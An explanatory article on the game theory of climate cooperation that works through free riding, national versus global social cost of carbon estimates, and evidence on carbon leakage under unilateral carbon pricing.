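# Why States and Firms Fail to Cut Emissions Together: Game Theory and the Record of Climate Agreements

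## What makes cutting emissions a collective action problem?

Greenhouse gases, chiefly the carbon dioxide (CO2) that comes from burning coal, oil and gas, trap heat in the atmosphere and warm the planet. Governments have been negotiating about them since the early 1990s. They signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 has every party write its own pledge. Yearly emissions meanwhile rose by about two thirds, from 32.1 billion tonnes in 1990 to 54.1 billion in 2025, on the figures in the European Commission's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026). (Those totals convert methane and the other gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect, and leave out land use and forestry.)

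Economists usually explain the failure to cut emissions as a collective action problem. According to *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a situation in which everyone in a group would be better off if all acted than if nobody did, yet conflicting interests may still lead to an outcome that is worse for every member.

### Public goods, externalities and sovereignty

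A stable climate is a public good, meaning that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. Street lighting is a local public good, but a stable climate is a global one because CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere. A tonne from a power station in Poland does the same harm as a tonne from a lorry in Peru. A country that pays to cut its emissions therefore cannot withhold the benefit from countries that paid nothing. This allows free riding, which means benefiting from others' emission cuts without making a proportionate cut oneself.

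From the polluter's side, the same fact is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The owner of a coal plant pays for the coal and the wages but not for the warming, so the plant runs more than it would if the owner had to pay for the warming too.

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage done by one more tonne of CO2. The global social cost counts this damage worldwide, while the national social cost counts only the damage to one country. If the world consisted of ten identical countries and the global social cost were $100 a tonne, each country would bear $10 of damage from every tonne, whoever emitted it, and each tonne a country emitted would do $90 of damage to the other nine. In the simplest model in William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), a country's share of the damage equals its share of world output, so a large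 economy bears a larger share of the harm it causes than a small one does.

Within a country, the government can tax emitters for the damage they cause or cap emissions by law, though such measures are rarely popular, and the courts can enforce them. No authority can do this between countries. Nordhaus calls this obstacle the Westphalian dilemma, after the 1648 treaty from which international law takes its principles that states are sovereign, legally equal and free to run their internal affairs. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), adds that participation stays voluntary even after signature, since no institution can force a state to keep its word.

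Bargaining over property rights, another textbook remedy, also needs an outside enforcer, which countries lack. Ronald Coase argued that if the law assigns clear property rights and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient result whoever holds the rights at the start. Applied to the climate, this could mean giving each country a share of the atmosphere and letting them trade. For Barrett, the lack of an outside enforcer is what separates international commons from local ones.

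### Three games two countries might be playing

If nobody can compel a state to act, it chooses what to do based on what it expects other states to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A game has players, options open to each player, and payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for each player. Suppose the players are two countries, A and B, and each government acts as a single decision-maker that can either cut emissions or keep polluting.

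Three more terms do most of the work:

- A *best response* is the option that gives a player its highest payoff against a particular choice by the other.
- A *dominant strategy* is an option that is the best response whatever the other player does.
- A *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no single player gains by changing only its own choice.

The payoffs can be ranks, from 4 for a player's best outcome down to 1 for its worst. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, favour ranks because they avoid having to compare the value of a dollar in a rich country with its value in a poor one. There are 144 distinct games of this kind. They kept only the 25 in which both countries prefer joint cutting to joint polluting and each country's pollution hurts the other. In eight of these, both countries cutting is the only Nash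 equilibrium and also the best outcome for each. They doubt that the real problem is one of these eight, since twenty years of talks had by then produced so little. Three of the other seventeen come up often in arguments about climate policy.

In each table below, the first number in a cell is A's rank for that outcome and the second is B's. Nash equilibria are in bold.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B cuts | B pollutes |
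|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A pollutes** | 4, 1 | **2, 2** |

If B cuts, A gets 3 by cutting and 4 by polluting. If B pollutes, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by polluting. Polluting is better for A either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both pollute and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone defects than when everyone cooperates.

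DeCanio and Fremstad consider this the right table if each government cares most about its economic and military strength relative to its rival, because its worst outcome is then to cut alone. A signed promise to cut does not help by itself, because it leaves the ranks unchanged and each country still prefers 4 to 3. Something has to alter the payoffs, such as a penalty for polluting or a payment for cutting. However, any country that expects to be paid for cutting has a reason to announce that it is about to pollute more.

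**Coordination game (also called the stag hunt)**

| | B cuts | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | **4, 4** | 1, 3 |
| **A pollutes** | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |

The only change is that each country now prefers cutting together to polluting while the other cuts, perhaps because its government has come to see unchecked warming as a threat to its own survival. If B cuts, A's best response is to cut (a payoff of 4 rather than 3). If B pollutes, A's best response is to pollute (2 rather than 1). Neither option is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both cut and one in which both pollute. The alternative name, stag hunt, comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

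In this game a treaty could hold without any penalty, because neither country would gain by polluting while the other cuts. But mutual cuts can be hard to reach. A country that has watched the other pollute for decades may reasonably expect it to continue, and then polluting is its best response. A cautious government that picks the option with the better worst case will also pollute, because polluting guarantees it a payoff of at least 2 and cutting might leave it with 1. With many countries, cutting becomes the better choice for each one only once enough others cut.

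**Chicken (also called hawk–dove)**

| | B cuts | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 3, 3 | **2, 4** |
| **A pollutes** | **4, 2** | 1, 1 |

In chicken, the worst outcome for a country is that both pollute, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it is cutting alone. If B pollutes, A would rather cut alone (a payoff of 2) than pollute too and share in a catastrophe (1). If B cuts, A would rather pollute (4) than cut (3). In each of the two equilibria, one country cuts and the other free rides.

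Some cutting therefore happens, but the negotiation is a fight over who does it. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Modelling the global climate change problem* casts China and the United States in these roles and points out that if one could bind itself irrevocably to business as usual, the other would have to cut. Each therefore has a reason to look stubborn and wait. In the stag hunt caution favours not cutting, but here it favours cutting, which has the less bad worst case. Two very cautious governments would thus both cut, though each would be tempted to stop once it felt sure that the other would cut.

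Diplomacy has to do something different in each of the three games. In a prisoner's dilemma it has to change the payoffs, in a stag hunt it has to build trust, and in chicken it has to settle who pays for the cuts. Which game fits depends on how governments rank the outcomes, and that depends partly on how bad they believe warming will be. Barrett treats climate change as fundamentally a prisoner's dilemma, but grants that the separate decision whether to join a treaty can look like a coordination game. DeCanio and Fremstad think that a government that accepted the most serious reading of the scientific evidence would face a coordination game.

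### From two countries to nearly two hundred

The prisoner's dilemma extends easily to many players. Go back to the ten identical countries and suppose that avoiding one tonne costs $40. A country that avoids a tonne on its own spends $40 to spare itself $10 of damage, and so loses $30, while the other nine gain $90 between them. If all ten avoid a tonne each, every country spends $40 and escapes $100 of damage. All are $60 better off. Yet whatever the other nine do, each country saves itself $30 by staying out. (Some cuts cost less than $10 a tonne and pay for themselves at home, so a self-interested country does cut a little.)

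The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a free rider problem can exist without any free riders, because if nobody cuts emissions, nobody can benefit from others' cuts. It also notes that climate change has this structure only if nations are treated as players that last through time. The problem looks worse if the players are individual people, because those who emit now pass most of the damage to later generations, who have nothing to offer in exchange.

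Cooperation gets harder as a group grows. Hume wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but among a thousand, each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense". Mancur Olson turned this into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The larger the group, the smaller each contributor's share of the benefit, and the further the group falls short of its best outcome, unless it can reward those who contribute or coerce those who don't.

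Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) made the same logic famous for shared resources. Each herdsman on an open pasture keeps the whole gain from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so the herdsmen together ruin the pasture. The term "public good" fits a stable climate, which everyone can enjoy at once, but it obscures the fact that the atmosphere, like the pasture, has limited room. Each tonne of CO2 that one country emits leaves less of that room for others.

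The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that users can sometimes sustain a commons themselves, without the private ownership or government coercion that Hardin thought necessary. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes, among other cases, Swiss villages that managed shared alpine meadows for centuries and Spanish farmers who ran their own irrigation courts. Ostrom also recorded failures, and by comparing them with the successes she identified features that lasting arrangements tended to share. The resource and its users were clearly defined. Users helped make rules that suited local conditions, watched one another, and punished offenders lightly at first and then more heavily. They had cheap ways to settle disputes, and the government left them free to organise.

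The atmosphere meets some of these conditions. States write the rules together, and outsiders can estimate each country's emissions fairly well. It most plainly lacks a boundary. No group of states can keep a non-member's smoke out of the air the way a village can keep a stranger's cattle off its meadow. Even the high seas are easier to close off. Barrett recounts that Iceland extended its fishing limit in steps from three miles to two hundred between 1930 and 1975, and could then keep foreign boats away from its fish. The atmosphere also lacks effective graduated punishment. Ostrom's villagers often punished offenders on their own authority, so the absence of a world government may matter less than Barrett's contrast suggests. But a villager who was fined had to go on living in the village, whereas a state that dislikes its treaty obligations can leave the treaty and go on using the atmosphere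 as before.

### Who emits what

How hard it is to cut emissions together depends in practice on how many states are needed to make a difference. The 2025 shares below are European Commission figures reported in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026), and they again exclude land use and forestry.

| Emitter | Share of world emissions, 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 29.5% |
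| United States | 11.1% |
| India | 8.3% |
| European Union (27 states) | 5.8% |
| Russia | 4.8% |
| Indonesia | 2.5% |
| Japan | 2% |
| All others | about 36% |

Emissions are concentrated among a few large emitters, which is somewhat encouraging by Olson's reasoning, because a handful of governments could make most of the cuts if they agreed. But even if China stopped emitting altogether, 70% of the total would remain. According to the Commission's announcement in Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (2026), only 16 emitters, counting the EU as one, account for more than 1% each, so every other country can truthfully say that its own emissions hardly matter.

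Large emitters also argue that their own cuts would make little difference. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency, arguing for the repeal of its own finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, said that ending all emissions from American vehicles would have no measurable effect on global warming. The research institute Resources for the Future replied in its magazine, Resources, that US road vehicles alone emit more than a billion tonnes a year, and that only a handful of countries emit more in total.

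Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by a total of 7.2 billion, according to a UN Environment Programme summary that the website Desdemona Despair reprinted as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

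## How much would a country cut if it counted only its own benefit?

A country that considers only its own interests cuts emissions until a further cut would cost more than the damage it would prevent at home. Nordhaus calculated how much such a country would cut, using a model simple enough to solve by hand. In this model, each government chooses its climate policy once, permanently, and no other country rewards or punishes it for the choice.

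### Nordhaus's one-shot result

Countries in this model differ only in size. A country with a share θ (theta) of world output Q produces θQ. With no climate policy, it would emit σ tonnes per dollar of output. It chooses what fraction μ of those emissions to cut.

Nordhaus makes two assumptions about the consequences. Cutting costs the country αμ² of its output, so cutting twice as deep costs four times as much (a country starts with its cheapest cuts). And every tonne does the same damage, the global social cost of carbon γ, of which the country bears θγ. Its welfare is its output, minus the cost of cutting, minus its damage:

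W = θQ − αμ²θQ − θγ × (world emissions)

The next step is to find what one more tonne costs. Raising μ slightly costs 2αμθQ per unit of μ and avoids σθQ tonnes per unit of μ. Dividing the first by the second gives a cost of 2αμ/σ for the last tonne. The country gains θγ from that tonne, so it keeps cutting until the two are equal:

2αμ/σ = θγ, and therefore μ = θ × (γσ/2α)

The country can achieve this cut with a carbon price of θγ, because its emitters will then make every cut that costs them less than θγ. This self-interested price is the country's share of world output times the global social cost of carbon. If the global cost is $100 a tonne, a country with a quarter of world output charges $25 and a country with 1% charges $1. The efficient price, which counts damage everywhere, is γ, or $100 in both countries. Nordhaus notes that the price formula holds under other assumptions about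 abatement costs, but the formula for μ does not.

The world average carbon price, with each country's price weighted by its output, is γ times the sum of the θ². That sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. With ten equal countries, the index is 10 × 0.1², or 10%. Nordhaus estimates it at about 12% for actual GDPs, so the world's nearly two hundred economies are about as concentrated as eight equal ones. If every country acts alone, the average carbon price and the average depth of cuts are therefore about 12% of their efficient levels. A fuller Nordhaus model, with twelve regions and many periods, gave 11%.

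All this assumes that governments maximise national welfare, uninfluenced by ideology, party interest or short-sightedness. Whether larger countries actually set higher carbon prices is an empirical question.

### The ten countries, with numbers

Each of the ten identical countries bears $10 of the $100 of damage from every tonne. Suppose that cutting q million tonnes a year costs a country q²/2 million dollars. Each further million tonnes then costs about a dollar a tonne more than the million before it, so the 10-millionth tonne costs $10 to cut and the 100-millionth costs $100.

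Alone, a country stops at 10 million tonnes, where the next tonne would cost more than the $10 it saves at home. The efficient cut is 100 million tonnes each, where the last tonne costs as much as it saves all ten countries together. A country's yearly payoff is $10 for every tonne that anyone cuts, minus its own costs. In millions of dollars, with the Nash equilibrium in bold:

| One country's choice | The other nine cut 10 each | The other nine cut 100 each |
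|---|---|---|
| **Cut 10** | **10 × 100 − 50 = 950** | 10 × 910 − 50 = 9,050 |
| **Cut 100** | 10 × 190 − 5,000 = −3,100 | 10 × 1,000 − 5,000 = 5,000 |

Cutting 10 beats cutting 100 in either column, so it is the dominant strategy. But each of the ten countries gets 950 if they all cut 10 and 5,000 if they all cut 100, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

In both columns, a country does better by $4,050 million a year if it cuts 10 million tonnes instead of 100. The extra 90 million tonnes cost it $4,950 million and bring it only $900 million in benefits, whatever the others do. The difference is the yearly cost, in this example, of unilateral restraint, meaning cuts beyond a country's own interest with no assurance that others will do the same. It is more than four times what the country earns when everyone acts alone. The other nine countries gain $900 million each, or $8,100 million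 in total, without making any extra cuts themselves.

The result depends on the assumption that a tonne does $10 of damage to each country no matter how much the others cut. If damage per tonne rose steeply with total emissions, a country's best cut would depend on what the others did, and the game might not be a prisoner's dilemma.

Acting alone is also a little less bad than the tenfold gap in tonnes suggests. The ten countries together gain 9,500 when each acts alone and 50,000 when all cooperate, so a tenth of the cuts delivers 19% of the gain. This is because each country makes its cheapest cuts first, and those bring the largest net gain per tonne.

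### How much of the damage falls at home?

The American government has changed which damage it counts more than once. During President Trump's first term, the Environmental Protection Agency switched to the national social cost. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (Agarwala and Tol, 2026) reports that this switch, together with a higher discount rate, which gives future damage less weight, cut the official figure from $43 a tonne to between $3 and $5. The agency later returned to a global figure. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, recommends the resulting value of $210 for a tonne emitted in 2024. In Trump's second term, the White House told agencies to ignore the social cost of carbon unless a statute requires them to use it.

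The first estimates for individual countries, published in 2018, rest on statistical studies of how national economies have grown in warmer and cooler years. The estimated global cost was $417 a tonne of CO2, of which India bore $86, the United States $48 and China $24. Russia, Canada and northern Europe gained from warming. If every country had priced carbon at its own cost, those prices would have covered only about 5% of the global damage. That is less than half of Nordhaus's 12%, partly because China, the largest emitter, bore only about 6% of the harm.

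Agarwala and Tol object that the growth model behind those numbers overstates the harm in hot countries and understates it in cold ones. *Climate determinism reborn* (2025) raises a more basic problem with regressions of this kind. They use the level of a country's temperature, which has a long-run trend, to explain its growth rate, which has none, so small changes in the set-up shift the results a good deal.

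*National social cost of carbon* (Hwang and Tol, 2025) instead adds up effects on farming, heating and cooling, disease, storms, sea level and more for 198 countries. It puts China's own cost at $3.90 a tonne, Russia's at $1.80 and America's at $1.20, out of a world total of $8.40. India's cost is slightly negative, because extra CO2 makes its crops grow faster and this outweighs the other effects. By contrast, the 2018 estimates gave India the highest national cost and Russia a negative one. A carbon tax set at America's own cost of $1.20 a tonne would add about a quarter of a cent to a litre of petrol.

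These totals depend heavily on judgement. When Hwang and Tol lowered the rate at which they discount future welfare from 3% to 1% a year, the world total rose from $8.40 to $33.50 and China's cost rose to $9.70. When they replaced their sector-by-sector damages with a single damage formula for the whole economy, the total ranged from $1.10 to $189.20, depending on the formula. Agarwala and Tol's own global figure is only $7 per tonne of carbon, or roughly $2 per tonne of CO2, mainly because they assume that societies become less vulnerable as they grow richer.

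### A much larger estimate

Economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig think nearly all researchers have been measuring the wrong temperature. Studies usually test whether a country does worse in years that are unusually hot there, compared with other countries in the same year. This comparison removes any effect that hits all countries at once.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) studies the effect of global average temperature, which the comparison strips out. El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar cycles push this temperature up and down. Bilal and Känzig isolated the swings that earlier temperatures did not predict and followed world GDP per head for the next ten years. In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a rise scaled to 1°C lowered world GDP per head by 14% at its worst, six years later, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 22%.

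Because temperature swings fade and climate change does not, they converted this into the effect of a permanent 1°C of warming, a loss of more than 20% of world GDP. The same method with each country's local temperature gave a loss of about 3%, in line with earlier work. They attribute the difference to extreme weather. Heatwaves, droughts, storms and downpours become markedly more common after the globe warms but barely more common after a single country does, and these events account for about half of the loss.

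The resulting global social cost of carbon is $1,207 a tonne, with a 95% interval from $399 to $2,015, compared with $149 using local temperature. The first version of the estimate, reported by the Harvard Gazette (2024), was $1,056.

Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, then calculated what the United States and the European Union would do if each counted only its own losses. They used the same rule as Nordhaus, that a country cuts emissions until cutting the last tonne costs as much as the damage it spares the country. A tonne emitted in 2024 costs the United States $226 and the EU $216. Spreading the cuts over the years to 2050 lowers the figures to $182 and $174, since later benefits count for less. They compared these values with a curve of American abatement costs from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group.

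On that basis the United States would cut 86% of its emissions out of pure self-interest, and the EU 84%. Some 23 percentage points of this would pay even if warming did no harm at all, because some clean electricity and transport already costs no more than the dirty kind. With damages from local temperature the totals drop to 30% and 32%. (The EU result is shakier than the American one, because Bilal and Känzig had no matching cost curve for Europe and used the American one.)

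The table sets the American figures from these estimates side by side, in dollars per tonne of CO2.

| Estimate | World | United States alone | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and Tol | 8.40 | 1.20 | 14% |
| Bilal and Känzig, local temperature | 149 | 22 | 15% |
| First country estimates (2018) | 417 | 48 | 12% |
| Bilal and Känzig, global temperature | 1,367 | 226 | 17% |

The American share of the damage stays between 12% and 17%, while the dollar amount varies almost two-hundredfold. Most of the damage therefore falls abroad even in Bilal and Känzig's work, where other countries bear five sixths of the harm from an American tonne. Their conclusion differs because their damage estimate is so large that one sixth of it is more than most cuts cost. A country can't cut more than 100% of its emissions, so once its own damage justifies removing nearly all of them, it has little room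 to free ride. Nordhaus's 12% holds only as long as the efficient policy leaves plenty of emissions uncut.

### Is the large estimate right?

Bilal and Känzig's projected loss from 3°C of warming, 45% of world GDP, is at the top of the published range, according to the comparison in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages* (Owen and Schneider, 2026). The previous high was about 33%, from a 2024 paper that *Nature* has since retracted.

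Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026), in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, checked nine estimates of climate damage against actual economic outcomes. The International Monetary Fund forecasts each country's growth five years ahead without systematically allowing for changes in climate, so subtracting a sound damage estimate should make the forecasts more accurate. Most of the nine improved them, but only slightly. Bilal and Känzig's estimate made the forecasts worse in three of five periods between 2011 and 2019. It also implied falling or stagnant income in countries such as Canada, Japan and Egypt, whose economies grew.

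Emmerling and colleagues infer that Bilal and Känzig's estimate may overstate near-term harm. They do not take this as refuting the long-run projections, and the estimate did improve the forecasts when they scored the error accumulated over five years.

Curtin and Burgess (2026) argue in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* that historical GDP data cannot be used to determine how much damage climate change does. They say the relationship between climate and GDP varies too much between places and periods, and a few economic disasters and miracles sway the results. They do not deny that emissions do harm.

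In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, the commentator Roger Pielke, who rejects this whole branch of research, summarises a rerun of Bilal and Känzig's analysis in which the results proved sensitive to El Niño, the choice of time window and controls for each decade. Bilal and Känzig, however, report that their estimates stay similar when they leave El Niño out and when they use shorter periods. The objection that seems hardest to answer is to the conversion step, because nobody has observed a permanent 1°C jump, and a passing warm spell may not harm an economy in the way that lasting warming does.

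At the bottom of the paper's confidence interval, the global cost of a tonne of emissions is about a third of the headline figure, which would put America's own cost at around $70. The paper cites $80 a tonne as the average cost of measures to cut emissions, so it would no longer be clear that America gains by acting alone.

### Cleaner air

Avoiding climate damage is only part of what a country gains by burning less coal and oil. Power stations and vehicles also emit soot and sulphur, which make people nearby ill. Unlike the climate benefit, most of the benefit of cleaner air stays in the country that makes the cuts, so other countries have much less to free ride on.

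Parry, Veung and Heine (2014), in *How Much Carbon Pricing is in Countries' Own Interests?*, calculated what carbon price each of the twenty largest emitters should charge if it counted only local benefits, not a cooler climate. The average was $57.50 a tonne in 2010, mostly because of deaths and illness from coal smoke, and to a lesser extent because of traffic problems such as congestion. Prices at that level would have cut the twenty countries' emissions by 13.5%, or world emissions by 10.8%. The benefit varied widely across countries, depending partly on how many people live downwind.

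Local health benefits lead a self-interested country to cut more, but they don't reduce its shortfall from the efficient level. Suppose each tonne a country cuts in the ten-country example also prevents $20 worth of illness among its own people. Acting alone, it now cuts 30 million tonnes instead of 10 million, but the efficient cut also rises, from 100 million to 120 million. The shortfall is still 90 million tonnes, and closing it alone would still cost the country a net $4,050 million.

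The $57.50 figure also overstates the clean-air case for cutting CO2, because a government can fit smokestack filters that remove soot and sulphur but not CO2. A country that has already done so gains less clean air from cutting CO2.

### Which countries, and how deep

Under conventional estimates of climate damage, self-interest would lead even the largest economies to cut only about 30% of their emissions, and most of those cuts would pay for themselves even if climate change did no damage. Under Bilal and Känzig's estimates, the United States and the EU would cut around 85%. Together they produced about 17% of world emissions in 2025, so cuts that deep would remove about 14% of the world total. Bilal and Känzig give no figure for China. Its economy is about as large as the EU's, and if it were equally vulnerable to climate damage and faced similar costs, the three together could remove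 roughly 40% of world emissions without a treaty.

More than half of the world's emissions come from other countries, and Bilal and Känzig say that smaller economies may not find it worthwhile to decarbonise alone, because the damage a country suffers from each tonne shrinks with its economy. Even on their figures, an economy a tenth the size of America's, which is larger than Canada's or Brazil's, would bear about $23 of damage per tonne. That is about what the United States bears on conventional estimates, and it would justify a cut of about 30% if abatement cost the same as in the United States. An economy a hundredth the size of America's would bear about $2 per tonne, and would have little reason of its own to go beyond cuts that save money or clean its air.

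## What does a country lose by cutting emissions alone?

A country that cuts its emissions further than its own interest justifies pays for the extra abatement, for example by closing coal plants before they wear out. Its steelmakers and chemical firms may also lose sales, and with them profits and jobs, to foreign rivals that pay nothing for carbon. Finally, emissions may rise elsewhere in response and undo part of the cut, an effect called carbon leakage.

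The leakage rate is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and other countries emit 25 more as a result, the rate is 25% and world emissions fall by 75 tonnes. If the rate is above 100%, the cut raises world emissions. The rate is negative if emissions elsewhere fall too.

In the ten-country example, a country that cuts 100 million tonnes a year instead of 10 million has a net loss of $4,050 million. If 20% of every cut leaks, the extra 90 million tonnes lower world emissions by only 72 million. The country's benefit from them falls from $900 million to $720 million, and its net loss grows to $4,230 million. Leakage also reduces the country's benefit from each tonne it cuts from $10 to $8, so a country that counts only its own benefit cuts 8 million tonnes instead of 10 million.

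Leakage also raises the cost of each tonne kept out of the atmosphere. A measure that costs $40 per tonne cut at home costs $50 per tonne of global reduction if 20% of the cut leaks abroad, and $133 if 70% does.

Clausing et al. (2025) modelled what happens when the EU and the UK price carbon and other countries do not. In most cases, consumers and producers in the regulated markets lose more than their governments collect in revenue. At a carbon price of $100, the EU and the UK gain nearly $8 billion overall, but only if they also value every tonne of emissions avoided worldwide at $100. Bilal and Känzig estimate that the EU bears only about a sixth of the world's climate damage. If the EU and the UK counted only their own share of the avoided damage, most or all of that gain would disappear.

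### How emissions leak through markets

Emissions leak partly through the market for goods. A conventional blast furnace emits roughly two tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, so a carbon price of $100 per tonne of CO2 adds about $200 to the cost of each tonne of steel. Some buyers switch to a mill in a country without a carbon price, and that mill emits more as it fills their orders. Over a decade the effect can grow, because the steelmaker may build its next furnace abroad. If the foreign mill is dirtier, every tonne of steel that moves raises global emissions.

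Emissions also move abroad through the fuel market, even if no factory loses an order. When a large economy burns less oil, coal and gas, world demand falls and so does the price. Cheaper fuel leads drivers, power companies and factories in other countries to burn more. A border charge on imports can protect the home steelmaker, but it does not stop this.

Some effects reduce leakage. A carbon price encourages firms to develop cleaner methods, which firms abroad may copy. Higher carbon costs can also make people poorer, so that they buy less of everything, including imports. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) also counts leakage inside the regulated economy, as when a scheme covers only large plants and small, dirtier ones take over some of their production.

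### When other governments relax

A government may also respond directly to another country's cuts by deciding that it needs to cut less. Hoel (1991) analysed this possibility in *Global environmental problems*, and two countries are enough to show how it works.

Let the countries cut q₁ and q₂ tonnes, and let Q be the total. Each country gains aQ − bQ²/2 from the total and pays cq²/2 for its own cut. Here a is the benefit of the first tonne, b measures how quickly the benefit of a further tonne falls as the total grows, and c measures how quickly the cost of a further tonne rises. Country 2 takes q₁ as given and cuts until the next tonne costs as much as it brings:

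a − b(q₁ + q₂) = cq₂, and therefore q₂ = (a − bq₁) / (b + c)

For each extra tonne that country 1 cuts, country 2 cuts b/(b + c) of a tonne less. If b and c are equal, that is half a tonne.

If a = 30 and b = c = 1, both countries cut 10 without an agreement, for a total of 20, and each has a payoff of 350. If country 1 then doubles its cut to 20, country 2 lowers its own to 5, so the total rises only to 25. Country 1's payoff falls to 237.5 and country 2's rises to 425. The offset grows with the number of countries. With nine other countries and b still equal to c, each of the nine cuts a tenth of a tonne less for every extra tonne country 1 cuts, so together they offset 90% of it.

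This response disappears in the ten-country example because damage per tonne is constant, so b is zero. The real climate is probably close to this case over a few years, since one year's emissions add little to the CO2 already in the atmosphere. But deep cuts by large economies over several decades could lower the damage from a further tonne enough to weaken other governments' reasons to act.

Hoel also argued that if the countries later negotiate a treaty, total emissions may end up higher than if nobody had moved first, because a government that is known to cut anyway has less bargaining power. Hoel therefore doubted whether environmental groups were wise to press their own governments to cut alone.

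Two later papers show how one country's cut could lead others to cut too. Brandt (2013) assumes that governments are unsure how bad the damage will be. One government's costly cut can then credibly signal that the damage is high, and the others cut more. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, add trade to the model and split a country's best response into free riding, leakage and an income effect. If a poorer country earns more by exporting carbon-intensive goods, its people may want a cleaner environment and its government may tighten its policy. Whether governments have in fact followed leaders is a separate question. The leakage estimates below cover goods markets and, in some cases, fuel markets, but mostly leave out government reactions.

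### What models predict

Most estimates of leakage come from simulations in which economists add a carbon price to one region in a model of the world economy and compare emissions elsewhere with and without it. Branger and Quirion pooled 310 estimates from 25 such studies in a 2014 meta-analysis. Without border charges, leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25% of the region's emissions cut, with a mean of 14%.

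In a newer review limited to emissions trading systems, Chen and colleagues found a higher mean leakage rate of 27%, with estimates ranging from −8% to 90%. In their analysis, leakage falls by nearly 5 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions that the carbon price covers. One study they reviewed estimated leakage through lost competitiveness at 28% if the EU acted alone and 3% if China joined it.

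Estimates of leakage differ even between simulations of similar policies. According to the OECD's *EU carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2025), about 19% of the emissions avoided through the latest tightening of the EU's carbon market would leak abroad if the EU put no charge on imports. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research gives a much higher figure in *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally*. In its model, a European carbon price of $100 cuts emissions by 505 million tonnes a year in Europe but only 305 million worldwide, a leakage rate of about 40%.

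A small country loses more of its emissions cut to leakage. In *Carbon leakage in a small open economy*, Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart (2020) estimated that higher emissions abroad would offset about 70% of the cut from an economy-wide Danish carbon tax. In a model from TU Dresden (2025), leakage exceeds 100%, so global emissions rise, if the gap between countries' carbon taxes is wide enough. As production moves abroad, wages there rise but the carbon tax does not, so polluting becomes cheaper relative to labor and the relocated production becomes dirtier.

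### What happened in Europe

The EU Emissions Trading System, launched in 2005, is the largest test so far of a region pricing carbon ahead of most of its trading partners. It caps the emissions of more than 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries. Each plant must hand in a permit for every tonne it emits, and plants can trade permits, so the permit price works as a carbon price.

*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers inside the system with similar firms outside it, before and after it began. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% relative to the others in 2005–2007 and by 16% in 2008–2012. Colmer and colleagues detected no loss of output or jobs. The regulated firms had invested in cleaner equipment. They did not import more inputs or switch to purchased electricity, as they would have if they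 had been outsourcing their emissions. Permits never cost more than about $53 a tonne (in 2017 dollars), so the firms are unlikely to have spent more than that to avoid a tonne.

Multinational companies should be the quickest to shift emissions abroad, because they already have plants in several countries. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examines the region-by-region emissions that 1,122 of them reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project between 2007 and 2014. It finds no sign that the 261 companies covered by Europe's carbon market shifted emissions out of Europe.

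Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, reached the opposite conclusion. They located nearly 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals and estimated the emissions around each site using emissions maps rather than company reports. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not, emissions around French-owned sites in Africa rose about 2.4% more than around German-owned ones. Across Europe, companies that faced higher carbon prices cut investment and employment at home, while their worldwide investment stayed about the same.

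Känzig and colleagues argue that company reports cover only some large listed firms, and that firms may understate their emissions. Their own method may attribute a neighbour's emissions to a site. A leakage rate compares the extra tonnes emitted in Africa with the tonnes cut in Europe. A 2% rise at an African site does not give that rate, and the African totals may be small.

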